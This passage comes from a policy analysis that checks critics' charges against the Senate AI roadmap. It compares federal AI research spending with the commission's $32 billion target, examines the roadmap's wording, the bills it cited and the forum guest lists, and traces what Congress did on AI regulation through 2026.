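Schumer launched his SAFE framework at CSIS, whose *Innovation Lightbulb* makes a broader case for public money. Companies can't capture all the benefits of early research, so they tend to do less of it than society would want. One of its examples is interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside. That is a good argument for funding such research, but it doesn't rule out AI Now's objection, since the public could benefit from the results while large suppliers profit from the equipment.

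### What the government spent

The best figures come from the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates science policy. It publishes them through the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) programme, which tracks federal computing research. The totals cover both "core" AI research and the AI parts of other projects, such as robotics or the analysis of medical data, but exclude classified programmes. Of the $1.12 billion that NIH planned for fiscal 2025, only $309 million was core AI research, according to Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis*.

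NITRD describes the figures on its website as "nondefense", but they include DARPA, the armed services and other parts of the Defense Department. The fourth column of the table below leaves these out for a fairer comparison with the commission's target. It still includes AI research by the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency.

| Fiscal year | NSCAI schedule | Federal AI research, all agencies | Without the Defense Department and DARPA | Type of figure |
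|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $4 billion | $3.12 billion | $2.47 billion | Actual |
| 2024 | $8 billion | $3.91 billion | $3.11 billion | Actual |
| 2025 | $16 billion | $4.19 billion | $3.34 billion | Estimate |
| 2026 | $32 billion | $2.82 billion | $2.19 billion | President's request |

The first row comes from the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024), and the other three come from its *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). The 2023 row leaves out about $85 million in supplemental money, while the later rows include supplemental money, so part of the growth between 2023 and 2024 is a change in what was counted.

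The two supplements also give different figures for fiscal 2024 and 2025. The first lists $2,977.5 million enacted for 2024 and $3,316.1 million requested for 2025. The second lists an actual total of about $3,911 million for 2024 and an estimate of about $4,191 million for 2025. The council explained that agencies often spend more on high-priority research than they had requested, because researchers submit more proposals that fit the government's priorities.

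CSIS wrote that the government "invested roughly $3.3 billion" in non-defense AI research in fiscal 2025. That figure matches the president's request, which was a proposal rather than actual spending and included defense agencies. The later estimate without those agencies also happens to be about $3.3 billion, so CSIS's number is roughly right even though it was mislabeled. It is about a fifth of the $16 billion that the commission had scheduled for the year. The Atlantic Council, another think tank, said federal AI research funding had levelled out at around $3.3 billion a year. The revised figures suggest modest growth up to 2025, far short of annual doubling.

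CSIS put private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, about 35 times that year's federal total without defense agencies and more than three times the $32 billion target. Companies have spent far more since. Even the full $32 billion would have been small by comparison, but it could have paid for a great deal of research that companies neglect.

### From the 2026 cuts to the Genesis Mission

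The commission wanted $32 billion for fiscal 2026, but the Trump administration asked for $2.8 billion. That was a third less than the estimate for 2025, and both figures include defense agencies. The request would have cut funding for AI research by about 40% at both the NSF and the NIH. The council attributed the reductions partly to a drive for efficiency.

Congress refused to cut science as deeply as the administration wanted. In January 2026 the House voted 397 to 28, and the Senate 82 to 15, for a package covering many of the agencies on the senators' list. The NSF received $8.75 billion for all its work, a 3.4% cut rather than the 57% the administration had proposed, according to *Washington Update*, a newsletter from FASEB, a federation of biological research societies. Zhang (2026), in *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts*, reported slight increases for NIST and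 the Energy Department's Office of Science.

NIST's budget rose from about $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion, but $663 million of the new total was for projects that members of Congress had chosen individually, according to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026). Funding for its own laboratory programmes fell slightly. Congress did tell NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*.

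These are mostly budgets for whole agencies, so they don't add up to a final AI total for fiscal 2026. The Energy Department does give its own total for that year, $889 million, up from $769 million the year before. That figure includes nuclear weapons work, and the department counts AI spending more broadly than the council does.

The largest new federal effort is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. In July 2026 the administration announced more than $5 billion in commitments to it, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The announcement gives no yearly breakdown. Skinner (2026) described the main part as 278 Energy Department awards sharing "up to" $5 billion, so the final amount could be lower. Even if agencies spent the whole $5 billion in one year, added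 to the 2025 level for nondefense agencies, the total would be only about $8.3 billion. Some of the projects are for defense, including the design of weapons components.

The administration's request for fiscal 2027 would concentrate more of the money in the Energy Department. The NSF's total budget would fall by more than half, to $4 billion, according to George Mason University, while the Energy Department's AI spending would more than double, to $1.97 billion. All of that increase is in the $1.2 billion for supercomputers and the Genesis Mission. The department's other AI work would fall back to its fiscal 2025 level of $769 million.

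## Whether the text, the guest lists and later laws support the charge

Congress never provided anything close to $32 billion a year, so the AI industry did not get the windfall some critics feared. But critics also objected to what the senators asked for, whom they heard from and how long they took. Public documents offer some evidence on all three objections.

### The wording

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group used the same main verb, "encourages", for the money and for most of the rules, though critics complained about verbs such as "consider" and "explore". The wording for the two differs in the task that follows "encourages".

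| Subject | What the senators asked for |
|---|---|
| Non-defense AI spending | Reach "at least $32 billion per year", with emergency money until then |
| Privacy | A "strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" |
| Finance | "Develop legislation" to make financial companies use accurate data in AI models |
| High-risk uses | "If necessary", place "case-by-case requirements" on them |
| Testing before release | "Develop an analytical framework" for when to require it |
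| Social scoring | "Consider legislation to ban" it |
| Liability | "Consider whether there is a need" for more standards |
| Explainability | "Explore if and when" a requirement may be necessary |

To follow the roadmap's spending advice, appropriators would have to put a large sum into a bill, but a committee could do everything the senators asked on liability by holding one meeting and deciding that existing law was good enough.

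Privacy and finance are the clearest exceptions. The senators endorsed a privacy law outright but didn't name the American Privacy Rights Act, a draft the chairs of the two relevant committees had already released, according to the law firm Steptoe. They also wrote that the government "must ensure appropriate testing and evaluation" of the AI systems it buys, which would affect only companies seeking federal contracts.

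The passage on high-risk uses is weaker than it first appears, because a committee would have to find a gap in existing law and then decide that new requirements were necessary. Frazier (2024) pointed out in *The Road to Regulating AI* that the senators never made clear what counts as a high-impact use. The testing framework would only help Congress decide when to impose a legal duty.

Some industry requests got equally soft wording. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted easier immigration for skilled workers, and the senators asked committees only to "consider legislation" on it.

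The roadmap's conditions are more one-sided. The senators said that transparency requirements should not "inhibit innovation", and that any risk regime should protect companies' proprietary information and allow innovation to continue. They directed some of the research money towards privacy, security and explainability, but did not ask companies that received public money to test their systems or publish anything in return. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, saw "minimal calls for explicit guardrails" in the document, which is a fair reading.

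Two criticisms of the text are wrong. One critic attributed the phrase "impede innovation" to the senators, but it does not appear in the roadmap. The other criticism is that the senators ignored open-source models, but they asked committees to investigate how the risks and policy questions differ between open and closed releases.

Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Frazier that she welcomed the roadmap's focus on what AI systems can do, rather than on proxies such as computing power. But she wanted Congress to clarify the liability of companies whose models have certain biological capabilities, and thought uncertainty about it might be holding back innovation.

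### The six bills

The six bills that the senators cited by number are better evidence than the verbs because their contents are definite.

- S. 2714, the U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act of 2023*, would set up NAIRR for researchers and students at universities, nonprofits, federal agencies and some small businesses.
- S. 4178 would establish the AI Safety Institute in law and have it develop voluntary standards, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024* (2024).
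- S. 4236, the *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2024*, would have the National Science Foundation award prizes of at least $1 million, or $10 million for a breakthrough on cancer.
- S. 2330, the *Small Business Technological Advancement Act* (2023), would let small companies use federal business loans to pay for software and cloud services.
- S. 2138 would have the Labor Department measure how automation affects jobs, according to LegiScan's *Workforce DATA Act* (2023).
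- S. 3050, the *Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act of 2023*, would have five financial regulators report on the gaps in their own knowledge of AI.

None of them would put binding duties on AI developers. S. 4178 comes closest to addressing safety, but the Senate Commerce Committee specified that the bill would give the standards agency no new enforcement power and that its testing programme would not force anyone to disclose information. The bill would also require Congress's auditors to report on regulations that hinder AI innovation. S. 3050 might have led to regulation eventually, because it would have required the financial regulators to say what extra powers they needed.

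The roadmap's omissions are just as revealing. It mentions neither of the two election bills that the Senate Rules Committee approved the day it came out, which would have created binding rules for AI-made content. It also leaves out S. 3312, a bill on AI "innovation and accountability". According to the Congressional Record's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), Thune had introduced that bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar and four other senators from both parties.

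The four senators mostly promoted their own bills, which is a simpler explanation for the selection than industry influence. Each bill on the list had at least one of them as a sponsor or cosponsor, and Young was on five of the six. The selection still favoured funding and study over rules, but it doesn't look like a list that companies wrote.

The CREATE AI Act is evidence against part of the charge. Its sponsors complained that access to computing and data was "often limited to very large technology companies", and researchers at those companies could not have used NAIRR. But NAIRR would have had to offer commercial cloud services, which supports AI Now's point about who sells the infrastructure.

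### Who was at the forums

The roadmap's appendix lists 174 places at the forums, filled by 169 people because five attended twice. The table below groups them by the affiliation printed beside each name. "Companies" includes investment firms, consultancies, a law firm and two former chief executives.

| Forum | Names | Companies | Trade associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaugural | 31 | 16 | 3 |
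| Innovation | 21 | 8 | 0 |
| Workforce | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| High-impact uses | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| Elections | 18 | 5 | 0 |
| Privacy and liability | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Transparency and copyright | 19 | 8 | 3 |
| AI risks | 17 | 7 | 0 |
| National security | 21 | 9 | 1 |
| **Total** | **174** | **68** | **9** |

Companies filled 39% of the places, or 44% including trade associations. The shadow report's figure of 41% with ties to the tech industry is therefore plausible, although the two counts measure different things. The company count includes Mastercard and Sony Music, which few people would call tech companies.

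The first forum, which drew most of the publicity, was the most corporate. Its list has 31 names, but nine are second representatives of organizations already on it. Leaving those out gives 22, the number of guests reporters gave, and half of those 22 came from companies. Amazon, whose lobbying the shadow report cited, sent nobody to any of the nine forums.

Schumer's claim that labor leaders sat alongside executives is also true. Unions had 16 of the 174 places, and at the workforce forum they outnumbered companies five to four.

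The shadow report seems to have overstated the absence of critics. The forum on high-impact uses included Surya Mattu, who had investigated predictive policing software as a data journalist. The national security forum included Patrick Toomey of the ACLU and Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice, who represented programmes concerned with civil liberties. They were still a small minority at that forum, which also included Palantir, Anduril and seven other companies.

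Affiliations are a poor guide to opinions. Schmidt, the former Google chief, appears in the appendix as the chair of a nonprofit, the Special Competitive Studies Project. Cathy O'Neil, who wrote a well-known book on the harm algorithms do, counts as a company executive because she runs a firm that audits them. A head count also cannot show who spoke most, who met the senators privately or whose arguments the senators adopted.

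Two of the main advocates of the $32 billion figure were guests at the forums. Schmidt, the NSCAI's chair, attended the first and last, and Ylli Bajraktari, who had been its executive director, attended the first two. However, the senators could have found the figure in the commission's report without them.

The second forum also included Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who later criticized the roadmap. If the senators' summary is right that everyone there backed the NSCAI's spending levels, then both critics supported the money, and the call for it did not come only from industry. Their support would be consistent with also wanting enforceable rules.

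### What Congress did next

The election bills were the first test of whether committees could turn the roadmap's themes into law. Feiner reported in The Verge that the Rules Committee voted 11–0 for a bill giving election officials guidance on AI. It voted 9–2 for each of two other bills, one banning certain AI deepfakes of federal candidates and one requiring disclaimers on political advertisements made substantially with AI. Only the guidance bill had support from both parties on the committee, according to The Hill's *Election-related AI bills test bipartisan support for regulation*.

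On 31 July 2024 Klobuchar, who chaired the committee, asked the full Senate to pass the deepfake ban by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Schumer spoke in favour, saying the bills reflected ideas from the roadmap. Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the committee's senior Republican, objected that the ban was too broad and would chill protected speech, according to the Congressional Record (2024). Klobuchar told the Senate that OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce had all endorsed the ban, so this was not a case of large AI companies blocking a rule they disliked. None of the three bills became law.

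The bills that industry liked did little better. The Commerce Committee did not formally send S. 4178 to the full Senate until 18 December 2024, about two weeks before the term ended, according to the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). None of the six bills in the roadmap became a law of its own that term. Some came back later:

- The House passed a version of the small-business loan bill, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Small Business Technological Advancement Act*.
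- Booker, Rounds and Heinrich revived the prize competitions, according to Sen. Cory Booker's office's *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026).
- Young co-sponsored a new bill in June 2026 to measure AI's effect on workers, which the U.S. Senate (2026) sent to committee.

The privacy law ran into an old dispute between Republicans, who wanted one national standard, and Democrats, who wanted to keep stricter state laws, as Steptoe explained in May 2024. The American Privacy Rights Act expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

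The clearest success is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The senators had supported "consideration" of such legislation. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent, the same method that had failed for the deepfake ban. The law imposes duties on people who post images and on platforms, but not on companies for building the models.

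By 2025 the main fight in Congress over AI was about whether to stop states from regulating it. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, backed a measure to restrict state AI laws, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) described the order as an attempt to bar states from regulating AI, though a president cannot repeal state laws by order. The roadmap's four senators had not asked for such a bar.

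Some members of Congress also took up the question of when the government should require testing before release, which the senators had left to committees. In December 2024 Mitt Romney and other senators introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which proposed an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would make developers of advanced AI take part in an Energy Department evaluation programme before deploying their systems. Proposals in 2026 included the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. None of these had become law by early December 2026.

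### Did the roadmap cause the delay?

The timing gives the "stalling tactic" charge some support. The CREATE AI Act went to the Commerce Committee in July 2023, before the forums, but the committee approved it only a year later, after the roadmap came out. A week before publication, Axios (2024) reported that Schumer had not explicitly endorsed any AI bill. Committee chairs may well have hesitated to spend time on bills while the majority leader was preparing his own recommendations.

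But lawmakers didn't have to wait for the AI Working Group. Klobuchar scheduled her election bills without its approval, Gold reported for Axios. Axios also attributed the slow progress to lawmakers being busy with bills they had to pass, such as those that fund the government.

Steptoe predicted most of what followed. Few working days remained before the November election, and spending and defense bills would take up many of them. Schumer's decision to move separate bills instead of one package also had a drawback, since each committee had other priorities and a series of small AI bills would divide attention. Mintz's *Senators Advance Three Election-Related AI Bills Out of Committee* (2024) pointed to disagreement among congressional leaders about how to regulate AI.

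The senators are partly responsible for how little time committees had. If they had published in December 2023, right after the last forum, committees would have had five more months. But any bill would still have had to pass the Republican-controlled House and, if opponents filibustered, win 60 votes in the Senate. Earlier publication would not have changed Fischer's free-speech objection either.

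Kak and West were right that the chance to pass laws was closing. After Republicans won the Senate in November 2024, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, said bias was unlikely to be a priority, according to Roll Call's *Schumer's AI road map might take GOP detour*. But the spending plans were also in trouble. Andrew Lokay, an analyst at Beacon Policy Advisors, expected the $32 billion to be "a tough sell" to a party that wanted to cut the budget.

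Lobbying is the hardest factor to weigh. Tanglis and O'Grady, writing for Public Citizen, counted 1,332 federal lobbyists working on AI in 2022 and 3,570 in 2025, more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists. They concluded that this surge had "effectively throttled" federal regulation. Corporate clients and their trade groups accounted for 82% of lobbying assignments in 2025, but the figures don't show which bills the lobbyists stopped. The count includes people working on data centers and self-driving vehicles, and most of the corporate lobbying came from outside the traditional tech sector. Some of the growth may also be a response to Congress's interest in AI rather than a cause of its inaction.

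Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* reported that the White House's wish to see AI companies succeed had largely displaced talk of regulating the most advanced ones. Lobbyists turned back to Congress in March 2026, after the administration published a framework that needed legislation, according to Bloomberg Law's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going* (2026).

Congress's record after Schumer lost control of the Senate's schedule is the best evidence against blaming the roadmap for most of the delay. From January 2025, committees had no forums or recommendations to wait for, and one party controlled both chambers and the presidency. Nearly two years later, Congress still had not passed a general law regulating AI.
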